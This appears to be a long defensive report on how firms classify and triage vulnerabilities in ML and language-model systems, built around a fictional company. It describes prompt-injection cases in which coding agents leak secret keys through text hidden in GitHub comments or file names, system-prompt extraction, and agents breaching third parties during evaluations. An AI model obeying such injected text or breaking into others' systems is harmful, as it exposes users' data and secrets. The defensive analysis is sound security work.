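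People expect models to make mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one e-mail is of little use, and even thousands of missed e-mails may only require updating the training data. A report is more valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. Cattell and colleagues therefore separate one-off errors, which fall within the model's normal error rate, from systematic errors, where the model fails on a whole category. They make an exception for errors so bad that a single case matters, such as when Google's image software labelled a Black person as a gorilla.

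They use a model's card, a document in which the developer describes what the model is for and how well it works, to decide what is outside the model's intent. In one example, the maker of a malware detector promises to flag at most one in 1,000 harmless files and to miss at most one in ten malicious files. The maker can also list known problems it does not plan to solve, which are then out of scope. The card should cover the complete system, because a filter around a language model may allow a company to promise things that the model's supplier cannot.

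A company that promises little will have few flaws by this definition. Cattell and colleagues note that Meta published an extensive model card for Llama 2, while Mistral's card for a base model was too sparse for their process. They propose an independent panel to settle disputes, so that a company could not reject a report just because no one else had the data to check it. The panel could hold a company to its promises, but a short card would contain few to enforce. Larkfield avoids part of this problem if it writes the promises for its own use, because it loses money when they are too weak.

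### What can get a CVE

The CVE Program is the outside body with the most influence on what people call a vulnerability. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) combines two of the ideas above. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, then repeats CERT/CC's words about violating a security policy. The program authorises organisations, many of them product makers, to assign CVE numbers.

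Under the current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, these organisations may not assign or refuse a number solely because a product uses AI. They do not need to wait for a fix before assigning one. If a supplier says its product has a vulnerability, they should normally accept that, but a supplier's refusal need not be final. When a problem is already public and the responsible organisation declines to assign a number or does not answer within 72 hours, a higher authority in the program must decide whether a vulnerability exists. An organisation that cannot decide after a reasonable effort should assign the number.

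Other CVE rules count against giving a number to a flaw like the one in Larkfield's classifier. Being able to get past "inherently imperfect detection" is not normally a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. The CVE Program does not mention machine learning in that rule, but a fraud classifier is imperfect detection in the ordinary sense. Flaws in products that were never publicly available should not get numbers either, and Larkfield built the classifier for its own use.

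Past decisions about whether flaws in models get a CVE follow no clear pattern. Cattell and colleagues report that researchers' discovery of a way around Cylance's malware detector led to a public warning from CERT/CC but no CVE. A flaw in Proofpoint's system did get a CVE, after the system returned scores so exact that outsiders could copy the model behind it. Spring and colleagues mention a CVE for a flaw in Apple's Face ID, which Apple fixed by improving the machine-learning models.

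Prompt injection is better established. MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses has an entry for it, and *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, links 29 vulnerabilities to that entry. One let attackers extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs) from the software-development platform GitLab. Another let a logged-in user get a chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. So the people who assign numbers to vulnerabilities have already fitted some attacks on language models into the ordinary system.

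They have mostly attached these numbers to applications. The program's AI working group told the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the rules, that most problems arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA takes the same position and proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to this model, so that a number would help users find and repair it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. Its main exception is a model that somebody has deliberately poisoned to misbehave when it receives a hidden signal, because users can identify that file and stop using it.

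NVIDIA's second question is more convincing, because a number shared by every language model wouldn't help anyone choose a safer one. The first depends heavily on what counts as the intended function. NVIDIA says a model tricked into a wrong answer is still performing inference as designed, but Larkfield designed its classifier to catch fraud, not just to turn numbers into scores.

One of the CVE rules gives a better reason to look at the application. It covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number; otherwise, they all share one. David C's advice to limit what a confused model can do suggests that builders can use language models securely, at least for some purposes. By this rule, Larkfield's assistant would have its own vulnerability, and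 Larkfield could not pass the whole problem to the supplier.

### Six cases

Two more cases help test the definitions. In the first, a programmer asks a coding assistant for help, and it recommends a software package that does not exist. An attacker notices, registers the name and uploads malicious code under it. The next programmer who follows the same advice installs the attacker's code. In the second, agents break into other people's systems with no outsider directing them. In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed breaches of this type that had happened during security evaluations.

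The answers below are inferences from the wording of the definitions and rules. "Damage" means a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability that someone suffers or could suffer.

| Case | Broken security policy | Damage | Exploited weakness to record | Flaw | Eligible for a CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest misclassification** | No, within the agreed error rate | No | No, there was no attack | Only if systematic or very serious | No |
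| **Deliberate evasion of the fraud classifier** | Depends on how the policy counts misses | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless listed as a known problem | Probably not |
| **Jailbreak affecting only the user's own session** | Only if content rules are security rules | No | Yes, as an attack on the model | Yes, if the provider promised to prevent it | Usually not |
| **Indirect prompt injection** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless listed as a known problem | Yes, for the application |
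| **Invented package name that an attacker registers** | Unclear whose policy applies | Yes, once someone could install it | Yes, once an attacker uses it | Yes, if the model repeats the name | Unclear for the assistant, no for the malicious package |
| **Agent breaches a third party, no outside attacker** | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since nobody attacked the agent | Yes | Not for an unreleased agent, but yes for a hole it used in a public product |

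Indirect prompt injection is the easiest case to settle. Every column has a yes, and the only condition is that Larkfield has not excluded it from its promises. The two teams can therefore agree that the researcher found a vulnerability even if neither accepts the other's definition.

Most of the uncertain answers in the policy column arise because nobody wrote the policy down. With a jailbreak, the provider's content rules are usually explicit, but it is unclear whether they are *security* rules. A user who gets a phishing e-mail out of Larkfield's assistant has broken the terms of use without gaining access to anyone's data. Some suppliers settle such questions in advance by publishing lists of what they accept. With the invented package, the coding assistant's maker may never have promised that every package the assistant recommends exists, while the programmer's employer may have a firm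 rule against installing unknown code.

Whether a vulnerability needs an adversary matters most for the agent. Neither CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability nor Cattell's definition of a flaw requires one, but Bieringer and colleagues study only incidents caused by attacks. A company that defined vulnerabilities that narrowly might treat a break-in by its own agent as poor model behaviour and the same break-in by a person as an emergency, although the victim's loss would be the same.

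Intent is also hard to establish when a report arrives. Nobody can tell from a single payment in Larkfield's logs whether a fraudster chose it to fool the classifier. A more practical test is whether someone *could* cause the failure again on purpose. The same test works for the invented package name. An attacker gains little by registering a name if the assistant makes up a different one every time, but if it keeps recommending the same name, he can register it before the next programmer asks.

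People disagree for a more practical reason about whether a vulnerability must have a fix. NVIDIA wants CVEs to track discrete weaknesses that somebody can repair. Some CERT/CC analysts had a similar concern about deadlines that nobody could meet for gradient descent. The CVE Program's rule, which doesn't require a fix to exist, suits Larkfield better, because a stranger can redirect a payment just as easily when nobody knows how to retrain the model. Larkfield can change its deadlines so that a mitigation or a recorded decision to accept the risk meets them. When people say "we can't fix it", they often mean only that nobody can fix the model, and the company could still remove the assistant's ability to send payment requests.

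### Write down what each model must never allow

The teams can avoid much of this argument by starting with the policy. For each learned component, they write down what it must never allow, in words that a customer would understand. The security team knows what attackers want, the ML team knows how often the model fails, and the product manager knows what the product can do. Larkfield's list might begin like this:

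- **Invoice assistant.** Text in an incoming e-mail must never send money to an account that the customer has not approved.
- **Invoice assistant.** One customer's messages must never reach anyone else unless that customer chose to send them.
- **Fraud classifier.** No outsider should have a repeatable method that gets more than one in five of his frauds through.
- **Coding tools.** No new software package may enter Larkfield's products until a person has checked where it came from.

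The ML team may correctly object that it cannot guarantee some of these rules. But ordinary code can enforce the first rule, which covers where the money goes, by holding any request that names a new account until the customer approves it. If no part of the system can enforce a rule, the teams should find that out before launch and either change the product or have someone with the authority accept the risk.

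The rule for the classifier needs a number because the model will always miss some frauds. It counts the attacker's attempts, not the whole month's payments, so the fraudster gains nothing by stopping at 22. Someone must also check that a reported method works, since a person who tried hundreds of payments could report only the few that passed. Cattell and colleagues worry about the same selection in reports of biased models. Larkfield can try the method on ten new test payments. If six or more got through, that would be good evidence of a breach, because a method with a true success rate of one in five would do that well less than 1% of the time.

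Once the list exists, Larkfield can define a vulnerability as *any condition in one of our systems that lets something on the list happen, whether or not anyone intends it and whether or not we know how to fix it.* An honest payment held by mistake is not on Larkfield's list, so the ML team handles it as a model-quality problem. The researcher's invoice breaks the first rule, so the condition that allowed it is a vulnerability. A jailbreak that produces a phishing e-mail breaks none of the four rules, so Larkfield would have to add one to treat it as a vulnerability.

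The list will have gaps, which is why CERT/CC's definition includes implicit policies. When someone reports a harm that nobody thought of, the two teams should decide whether they would have listed it and record the decision, so that they don't repeat the argument over the next report of that type. They should also review the list whenever someone connects a model to a new tool or data source.

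## Sort reports between the security queue and the model-quality queue

Somebody at Larkfield must apply its definition of a vulnerability to each report on the day it arrives. Security teams call this triage, which means deciding whether a report is valid, how severe it is and who must handle it. Vulnerabilities go into the security queue, and model-quality problems go into a separate queue for the ML team or the application team. If someone puts a report of a theft in the model-quality queue, it may wait there until the next monthly retraining.

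Microsoft and Google have both published their rules for sorting reports about AI. The rules were written partly to decide whom to pay, so Larkfield can't copy them unchanged. But both companies sort mainly by who gets hurt, and much less by how the model went wrong.

### Microsoft's bug bar

A bug bar is a published table that shows which kinds of report count as vulnerabilities and how severe each is. Marshall and colleagues wrote their 2019 guide to supplement Microsoft's bug bar. The guide covers only deliberate attacks that would lead to a security incident or a fix, not accidental failures.

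Some attacks in the guide would look like accidents to the people they hurt. In one, trolls misuse a word until an AI moderator bans it, which locks out legitimate users whose names contain that word. Those users would probably complain about a bad filter. In another, an attacker sets off so many false alarms that staff can't pick out the real ones.

In 2023 Microsoft put AI into the bug bar itself. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* announced three new categories:

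- **Inference manipulation.** The attacker changes the model's answer to a request without changing the model. Prompt injection and evasion belong here.
- **Model manipulation.** The attacker interferes with training, either by poisoning the data or by tampering with the training code or the model's design.
- **Inferential information disclosure.** The attacker uses the model's answers to work out something about its training data, its internals or other people's inputs.

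Older kinds of attack kept their existing classifications. Stealing a model from a badly configured storage account is ordinary information disclosure, and altering the stored model is tampering.

A wrong answer alone did not qualify. To report evasion, a researcher had to show a clear change to a valid input that consistently produced a wrong output and had a demonstrable security impact. For an injection, the text inserted into the prompt had to change the model's behaviour substantially. Poisoning counted only if its effect persisted in the finished model. If the manipulated answer affected only the attacker, Microsoft considered the report out of scope and suggested sending it to the product's feedback channel, as with other non-security bugs. Severity was higher when the answer reached other users or was used in decisions about them. Larkfield's fraudster would meet that condition, since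 the classifier's wrong answer costs somebody else money.

Microsoft's current *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* page rates most attacks by what the attacker gets and how secret it was. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which receives the reports, also considers how easy the attack is. "Confidential" in the table below includes Microsoft's "highly confidential" class.

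| What the attacker can do | Most severe case | Less severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, through injection or evasion | Critical if the victim does nothing | Important if the victim has to click or otherwise take part |
| Copy a model's design or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | Critical if confidential | Important if general, Low if public |
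| Rebuild a training record, or work out a sensitive detail in one | Important if confidential | Moderate if general, Low if public |
| Extract another user's input | Important if confidential | Low otherwise |
| Learn whether a record was in the training data, or a sensitive fact about the whole dataset | Moderate if confidential | Low otherwise |

Microsoft ranks copying a confidential model above rebuilding a person's confidential record from the model's training data, but doesn't explain why. Larkfield, which trained its classifier on other businesses' payments, might prefer the opposite order.

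Complaints about what a model writes go into a separate list with 11 categories, including hate speech, election misinformation, unfair treatment of particular groups and help with chemical or biological weapons. MSRC marks these reports as in or out of scope but gives them no severity. It considers how detailed the answer was, whether the information was already available and how the user obtained it. MSRC doesn't accept reports of child sexual abuse material and directs people to other channels. Microsoft says it welcomes the other reports, but without severities an outsider can't tell whether it handles the most dangerous ones first.

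### Google's reward programme

Google started paying for reports about generative AI in October 2023, through a programme that dealt with abuse. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe a security vulnerability as a loophole that needs a fix. An abuse risk often comes with a useful feature, so Google keeps the feature and adds protection against people who misuse it at scale. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible, such as finding a bug in open-source software that an ordinary scanner would also find, and copyright complaints, which had their own channel.

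Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year of its AI bug bounties, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate across Google's wider reward programme, so a security team has little reason to dismiss reports about AI.

Jailbreaks were out of scope for three reasons. They usually affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to judge. Google pays the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fully mitigating them may be impossible.

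Only the reason about the user's own session is much use to Larkfield. Larkfield pays no bounties, so it doesn't need to work out who reported a flaw first. Rejecting reports because the attack has endless variants would also exclude prompt injection, including attacks that steal from customers. Google itself said that jailbreaks do real damage and that it was working on better mitigations.

In October 2025 Google moved these reports into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that the program's managers admitted the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear". Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* says the program covers issues in which interaction with a generative AI system is integral to the problem. A single panel judges both abuse and security reports and pays the higher of the two possible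 rewards, so a researcher no longer loses money by choosing the wrong label.

Google's rewards depend on the damage and the product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists a top rate of $20,000 for flaws that let an attacker change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini, and $15,000 for such flaws in a standard product. Flaws that let an attacker steal sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 in minor ones. Bonuses for a report's quality and novelty can bring the total to $30,000. Google also pays for reports of model theft, lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment and some ways of making phishing convincing.

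Google still excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme. It also excludes alignment issues, where a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. Google told researchers that a reward programme was the wrong format for complaints about content. It wants people to use the feedback button in each product and include details such as the model and the context.

The press accounts disagree about prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine list it as out of scope, while TechRadar says Google pays for it. The list of rewards suggests both could be true. Google pays nothing for getting a model to follow instructions in a stranger's text, but it does pay if the text makes the model alter a victim's account or send out the victim's data.

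### OpenAI's separate safety bounty

OpenAI runs a public programme for security reports and, since March 2026, another for safety reports (OpenAI, 2026). The safety programme takes reports of serious abuse or harm that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Reports of someone gaining access to features or data beyond their permissions belong in the security programme. Staff from both programmes triage the reports and may move them from one programme to the other, depending on "scope and ownership".

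OpenAI lists indirect prompt injection against a victim's agent under safety, while Microsoft rates it as a security vulnerability. A company can therefore put it under either heading, provided the team responsible for that heading can act on it. Larkfield's security team handles thefts, so it should get the report.

OpenAI's public safety programme excludes jailbreaks, but the company periodically runs private bounties for jailbreaks that lead to particular harms, such as help with biological weapons. This lets OpenAI pay people to look for the few jailbreaks that might cause deaths while ignoring reports that a chatbot swears.

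### Four findings in Copilot

In January 2026 Microsoft closed four reports that John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, had filed about its Copilot assistant. According to the security company TecnetOne, he had used direct and indirect prompt injection to expose the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. HackingPassion, a security blog, also describes a way to bypass the limits on file uploads by encoding any file as plain text, and a way to run commands in Copilot's sandbox, a closed-off area meant to contain whatever runs there. Microsoft replied that the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

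Russell argued that these flaws allowed risky behaviour. Microsoft's own 2023 announcement gave him some support, because it listed extracting the system prompt as a type of vulnerability, with a severity that depended on how secret the prompt was. Microsoft's current page rules out system prompt extraction. Elsewhere, an assistant that revealed its hidden instructions has received a CVE, so Russell was not alone in thinking that this could count as a vulnerability.

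Microsoft based its decision on who is harmed. Its published Copilot bounty rules exclude prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. A user who reads the system prompt harms nobody else unless the prompt contains a password or a customer's details. Commands that stay in the sandbox don't affect other people either.

About a week after Russell's disclosure, Microsoft patched a different attack on Copilot. HackingPassion reports that a single click by the victim let the attacker keep extracting data, such as conversation history and recently opened files, even after the victim closed Copilot. The attacker was taking another person's data, and under Microsoft's current table an attack that needs one click would be rated Important.

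Microsoft was probably right about the system prompt. Users have many ways to get a model to repeat its instructions, so developers should keep secrets out of them. The upload restriction is less clear. If it is meant to stop malicious files from reaching other users, Microsoft should fix the bypass, but if it only keeps out files that Copilot can't read, Russell found a quality bug.

### One attack on three coding agents

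In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack that worked on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how he and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University carried it out. GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, can start an automated job whenever someone proposes a change or leaves a comment. The agents ran in these jobs, where they read text that strangers had written and had access to tools and secret keys. Instructions hidden in a title or comment could get an agent to reveal the keys.

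All three companies confirmed the finding. Anthropic rated it critical, paid $100 and blocked one of the tools that its agent could use. Google paid $1,337 and added behavioural instructions to the agent's system prompt. GitHub paid $500 and classified the problem as a known architectural limitation.

GitHub's explanation of the cause was reasonable, since a coding agent that couldn't read comments would be of little use. Guan also says the injection "is not a bug" in this setting, because the agent is designed to process such text. But he thinks the companies should change the design so that a code-review agent gets only the tools it needs for the review, and no program that reads strangers' comments can reach secret keys. He says Google's new instructions leave the agent's tools unchanged. He also expects new wording would get past Anthropic's fix, although he did not attempt a full bypass.

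Guan has the better argument about what should follow, because somebody still has to deal with a way to steal keys even if it is already known. That it is known may be a good reason not to pay for the report, and Microsoft's bounty rules list known vulnerabilities among the reports that usually earn nothing. Under Microsoft's table, the attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents would be Critical, because they started without any action from the victim. The attack on GitHub's agent would be Important, because the victim had to assign the attacker's text to the agent. GitHub belongs to Microsoft but runs its own bounty programme, so it didn't have to use that table.

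The payments are a poor guide to severity. Anthropic gave the same report its most severe-sounding rating and its smallest reward. If a supplier tells Larkfield that it paid only $100 for a report of a flaw, Larkfield still has to ask what an attacker could take.

### A file name that gives orders

In July 2025 the security company Tenable tried to report a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant inside the code editor Visual Studio Code. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* explains that the assistant's prompt included the names of the files in the user's project. An attacker could phrase a file name as an instruction to make the assistant open the file and follow the instructions in it. In Tenable's test, the assistant ran a script that sent the contents of another file to an outside website. The victim had to download the attacker's project and send the assistant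 a message, even just a greeting. The attack did not always succeed, and some steps needed the user's approval.

Microsoft decided this was not a vulnerability, because an existing feature, Workspace Trust, should prevent it. When a programmer opens a folder, the feature prompts them to say whether they trust its authors, and the editor limits what code can run if they don't. On this view, anyone who marks a stranger's folder as trusted has already agreed to let the stranger's code run, with or without an assistant.

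Tenable replied, in effect, that people don't use the approvals that way. A programmer working with an agent may approve one action after another without fully understanding them, and running a setup script is a normal step in many projects.

If Workspace Trust stops the attack in folders that the user has not trusted, Microsoft kept its promise and was entitled to decide that the report did not describe a vulnerability. But someone who trusts a folder to edit its files may not expect the assistant to treat a file's *name* as an instruction. The protection then depends on a decision whose consequences users may not understand. Microsoft could test whether they do by watching programmers open unfamiliar projects.

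The report also took a long time to reach anyone who could decide. Tenable first wrote to GitHub on 9 July. GitHub told it to use HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, but Tenable said it couldn't. On 6 August Tenable noticed that the assistant's newly published code named MSRC as the place to report flaws. MSRC opened a case that day and asked for screenshots or a video, but Tenable did not see the request until 4 September. Microsoft rejected the report on 3 October, 86 days after the first message. On 20 October Tenable sent Microsoft a draft of its advisory and mentioned that the attack still worked. Two days later Microsoft said it was sharing the data with its engineers. It could have done so on 3 October, since a finding that isn't a vulnerability may still be worth fixing.

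### Five questions for each report

Larkfield can use the same five questions for every report, whichever team receives it.

1. **Who could lose what?** Name a person or company and something they value, such as a customer's money. "The model's integrity" is too vague. Larkfield counts as a party, since it may have to refund a fraud. If nobody but the reporter is affected, the report is probably not about security.
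2. **Did anything cross a security boundary?** A security boundary is a line between parties or privileges that a system promises to enforce. Larkfield has written its promises down as a list of things each model must never allow. If an existing setting is supposed to protect users, test the attack with that setting on and find out how customers normally use it.
3. **Could an attacker cause it on purpose?** Try to repeat the failure, and record how often it happens. A report of a boundary crossed by accident still belongs to security.
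4. **How bad is the effect?** Rate what the victim could lose, and raise the rating if the victim need not do anything or if many customers are exposed. The skill of the attack doesn't matter.
5. **Which queue can deal with it?** A crossed boundary goes to security. A wrong answer that crosses none goes to model quality. If security can stop the present attack but only a better model can prevent close variations of it, open a linked report in each queue.

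The third question needs care with language models, because the same input can produce different outputs. Google says its staff sometimes can't tell whether a report is mistaken, whether they are testing it wrongly, or whether the failure happens about once in a hundred attempts. In the last case, a tester would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95).

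OpenAI's safety bounty requires an injection to work at least half the time. That saves its staff from investigating flukes, but an attack with a lower success rate can still be dangerous. Suppose a malicious invoice works on Larkfield's assistant one time in ten. A criminal who sends it to 20 customers has an 88% chance of robbing at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. E-mail costs him almost nothing, so he might as well send it to all of Larkfield's customers. Larkfield should therefore use the success rate to estimate the damage instead of setting a minimum.

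### Five reports at Larkfield

The first of these reports is the researcher's white-text invoice. The others arrive during the same month:

- A customer says that the assistant's summary of her invoices included a line from another company's invoice. It happened once, and she can't make it happen again.
- A bakery complains that the fraud classifier held its wage payments on three Fridays in a row.
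- A user sends a screenshot of a phishing e-mail that he persuaded the assistant to write. Only he has seen it.
- A retired fraud investigator writes that small payments to accounts more than two years old nearly always get through. Larkfield tries ten test payments, and seven pass.

The severities below borrow Microsoft's labels.

| Report | Who could lose what | Boundary crossed | On purpose | Effect | Queue |
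|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White-text invoice** | Customers, their money | Yes, the money goes to an unapproved account | Yes | Critical, since the customer does nothing | Security |
| **Another company's invoice line** | The other company, its private data | Yes, if the line is real | Unknown | Important until someone explains it | Security |
| **Held wages** | The bakery and its staff, time and goodwill | No | No sign of it | Poor service | Model quality |
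| **Phishing e-mail** | Nobody so far | No | Yes | Slight, as he could have written it himself | Model quality |
| **Old-account payments** | Customers and Larkfield, money | Yes, more than one fraud in five gets through | Yes | Important, with small sums but a method anyone can repeat | Both |

Larkfield is most likely to mishandle the report of the stray invoice line. There was no attack and nobody can reproduce the problem, so a busy person might close it as a hallucination, perhaps correctly. The security team can check by searching the other customers' invoices for the supplier, the amount and the date. If all three match a real invoice, the assistant has leaked it, and Larkfield must find out how. If they match nothing, the report can move to the model-quality queue.

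The bakery's complaint belongs with the ML team, which can investigate why a regular Friday payment seems suspicious. It would become a security matter if someone were causing the holds. For example, a rival might have sent dubious payments to the bakery's staff to make their accounts look bad. Marshall and colleagues had this sort of attack in mind when they wrote about false alarms, so the ML team should tell security if many customers report sudden holds or if the held payments have something odd in common.

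The report about the phishing e-mail would also change queues if the product changed. At present the assistant shows the e-mail's text to the person who asked for it. If the product manager later lets the assistant send e-mails from Larkfield's address, the same jailbreak could deceive people who trust that address, and triage would have to start again from the first question.

The investigator's report needs both teams. Starting this afternoon, security can have the payment system hold small first-time payments to old accounts, which protects customers but annoys some of them. The ML team has to get more examples of these frauds from the data team and retrain the classifier. If only security got the report, the fraudster could try accounts or sums just outside its rule, and he could carry on until the next monthly retraining if only the ML team got it. Each team should have its own report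 with its own deadline, and closing one must not automatically close the other.

### When "expected behaviour" ends the discussion

Some vendors in the 264-vendor study excluded AI flaws because they considered them expected behaviour. That description can be accurate, as it is for Larkfield's application code, which passed on the assistant's payment request as specified. But whoever closes a report for this reason has established only that the system matches its specification, which may itself be wrong.

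To prevent this, Larkfield can require a second sentence in every such closing note, saying what happens next. The product manager might agree to change the design. Someone with the authority might accept the risk in writing, with a date to review it. Or another team might take the report, in which case a named member confirms they have it before security closes its copy. "Known limitation" and "by design" should need the same second sentence.

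The teams can also pass a report back and forth for too long. If security sends a report to the ML team and the ML team sends it back, the two teams should discuss it that day with the product manager, who can decide where it goes. Until then, the report should stay in the security queue with its deadline still in force, because keeping a quality bug there does less harm than leaving a theft in the model-quality queue.

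### When the security queue fills up

A security team that accepts every report may miss the important ones. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reported on 5 October that Google had stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the reviewers. Google's wider programme receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*.

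Those floods were reports of supposed vulnerabilities, but complaints about content take up the same reviewers' time. Suppose Larkfield's security team can examine 30 reports a week, and each week it receives 10 security reports and 50 complaints about clumsy summaries. If it works through them in order of arrival, it examines about five of the security reports in the first week, and its backlog grows every week after that.

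Google has tried several remedies. Reporters to its AI programme must verify their findings and explain the threat in plain language, which also speeds up triage. They must send content complaints through the feedback button. From December 2026, Google will automatically publish reports that earned $10,000 or more once it has fixed the bug, so that researchers, and the AI agents they use, can see what a valid report looks like.

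Google also invites selected researchers to events. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes one on AI, held in Tokyo in April 2025, that produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. That is roughly $5,700 a report, compared with about $360 in the first year of public AI reports. The gap doesn't prove that invitations alone improve reports, because the invited researchers were probably better than average and reward rates may have differed. Still, Larkfield could ask two or three good testers to attack the assistant for a week, and would probably learn more than from an open call for bugs.

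A feedback button creates the opposite risk. The customer who saw another company's invoice line may click "bad summary", which sends her complaint to people who are not looking for leaks. Reading a random sample is not enough to catch such cases. If four of a month's 400 complaints are about security and somebody reads 50 at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the four is only about two in five.

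Larkfield can sort complaints better by adding one question to the feedback form: "Did you see someone else's information, or did money go somewhere you didn't expect?" A yes sends the complaint straight to the security queue. Some customers will tick the wrong box, so whoever reads the quality complaints should also search them for account numbers and the names of other customers.

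## Assign an owner to each defence inside the company

The retired investigator's report about old accounts is now in both of Larkfield's queues, but nobody has decided what to do about it. The security team wants to hold small first-time payments to old accounts. The application team would have to write that rule, and the staff who phone customers about held payments would have more calls to make. If some frauds still got through, somebody would have to decide whether Larkfield could accept them. Each of them could sincerely say that the problem belongs to someone else.

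### Five jobs called "ownership"

A manager who says "the ML team owns that" may mean any of five jobs:

1. **Finding the flaw.** Someone attacks the model, or notices an attack, and shows that it works.
2. **Choosing the mitigation.** Someone compares the possible changes and picks one.
3. **Doing the work.** Someone writes the rule, relabels the data or retrains the model.
4. **Paying the cost.** Someone gives up money, staff time or accuracy, often without having had a say in the choice.
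5. **Accepting the remaining risk.** Someone with the authority to do so decides to live with whatever the mitigation doesn't stop.

With an ordinary coding bug, one team can do nearly all of this, and a complete fix leaves no risk to accept.

Defences for a learned component are harder to keep within one team. *Treasury's Report on AI (Part 2)* (2024), the law firm Debevoise's summary of a US Treasury report, lists adversarial training, stress testing and human oversight as ways for financial firms to deal with evasion. At Larkfield, the ML team would do the adversarial training, which would make the model somewhat less accurate. The stress tests would need somebody who knows how fraudsters work. Human oversight would not change the model, but the payments department would have to hire reviewers.

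The owner of a defence is the person who chooses the mitigation, makes sure it gets done and is accountable if it isn't. Other people can do the remaining jobs, as long as each of them knows which jobs are theirs.

### Matching each defence to a skill

*Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?* (Gupta and Dasgupta, 2021) was an early attempt to divide the work. It treats the model as a black box, marks the points where an attacker could interfere with it, and matches each point to a defence and a profession. Software developers would clean inputs before they reach the model. Network and IT security staff would protect the connection to the model and the server it runs on. Data scientists would test the model for backdoors. Data scientists and network staff would both defend against attackers who probe the model and adapt.

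Gupta and Dasgupta assigned the jobs by skill. Adversarial training falls to data scientists because it requires training the model. They have to retrain it whenever somebody discovers a new attack, and the company may struggle to update every copy already in use. Filtering inputs avoids the retraining, but a fixed filter doesn't adjust when attackers change their methods.

The paper's question is who should implement defences, validate them and justify the need for them. Its table matches each attack point to a defence and a role but doesn't separate those three jobs. Larkfield can use it to decide who could do the work, but not who should judge whether the work is worth doing. The paper also leaves out poisoning, on the grounds that it isn't an attack on a deployed system. Larkfield retrains its classifier every month on recent payments, so this gap would leave nobody checking whether a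 fraudster had planted false examples.

### One team for everything

The best argument for giving every job to the ML team is that nobody else can change the classifier. Gupta and Dasgupta accept this argument for defences that involve training, but not for the rest. Companies can also end up with this arrangement by default, when the security team believes that the model is already safe. For their 2020 study, Kumar and colleagues spoke to the people in charge of building models and of security at 28 organisations. Many security analysts assumed that popular ML toolkits were inherently secure against manipulation, as they would expect of ordinary software from a large company. One analyst said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Only six of the organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

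An ML team that owns every defence assesses its own work, and nobody else can object if it puts accuracy ahead of security. Larkfield's ML team also has no control over the invoice assistant, because it didn't train the model and doesn't decide which tools the assistant can use.

Giving everything to the security team has more open support. Entrekin, deputy head of security at the bug bounty company HackerOne, writes in *Who Should Own AI Risk at Your Organization?* that his first answer was the most senior security leader, because that person usually owns a company's main security risks. Security teams also know how to deal with attackers, and many have someone on call at night.

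A survey by the security vendor Check Point suggests that many companies agree. According to TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds*, 44% of organisations named the head of security or the security team as primarily accountable for AI security risk, 40% named a committee drawn from several departments, and 36% named the chief information officer or IT leadership. These figures add up to 120%, so some organisations must have named more than one primary owner.

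The security team can't retrain a classifier, and in Kumar's study most security staff lacked the skills to defend one. Training may have improved those skills since, but even a skilled security team gets the blame for a theft and doesn't have to deal with the consequences of false alarms. It can ask for a stricter threshold every month without having to phone the customer when a false alarm affects a bakery's wages.

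### A central group or a committee

A company could instead hire people who understand both security and machine learning and put them in charge of securing all its models. They could build a set of test attacks once and use it on every product. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports a survey in which 10% of companies had a dedicated AI security team. In most of the others, the work fell to the existing IT or security staff.

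Such a group still depends on other teams to change their code and pay for the work. Without authority over budgets, it might be no more successful than the IBM developers who needed another team to fix that team's tool. Other teams may also stop looking for attacks themselves once the group exists. Larkfield, with only two learned components, would have trouble keeping a separate group busy.

Committees are much more common. Half of organisations have one for AI governance, according to IANS Research's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026). Entrekin recommends a council of department heads led by the data protection officer or whoever is responsible for privacy. His reason is that some questions, such as what counts as an unsafe answer from a model, involve legal, product and public relations staff as well as security.

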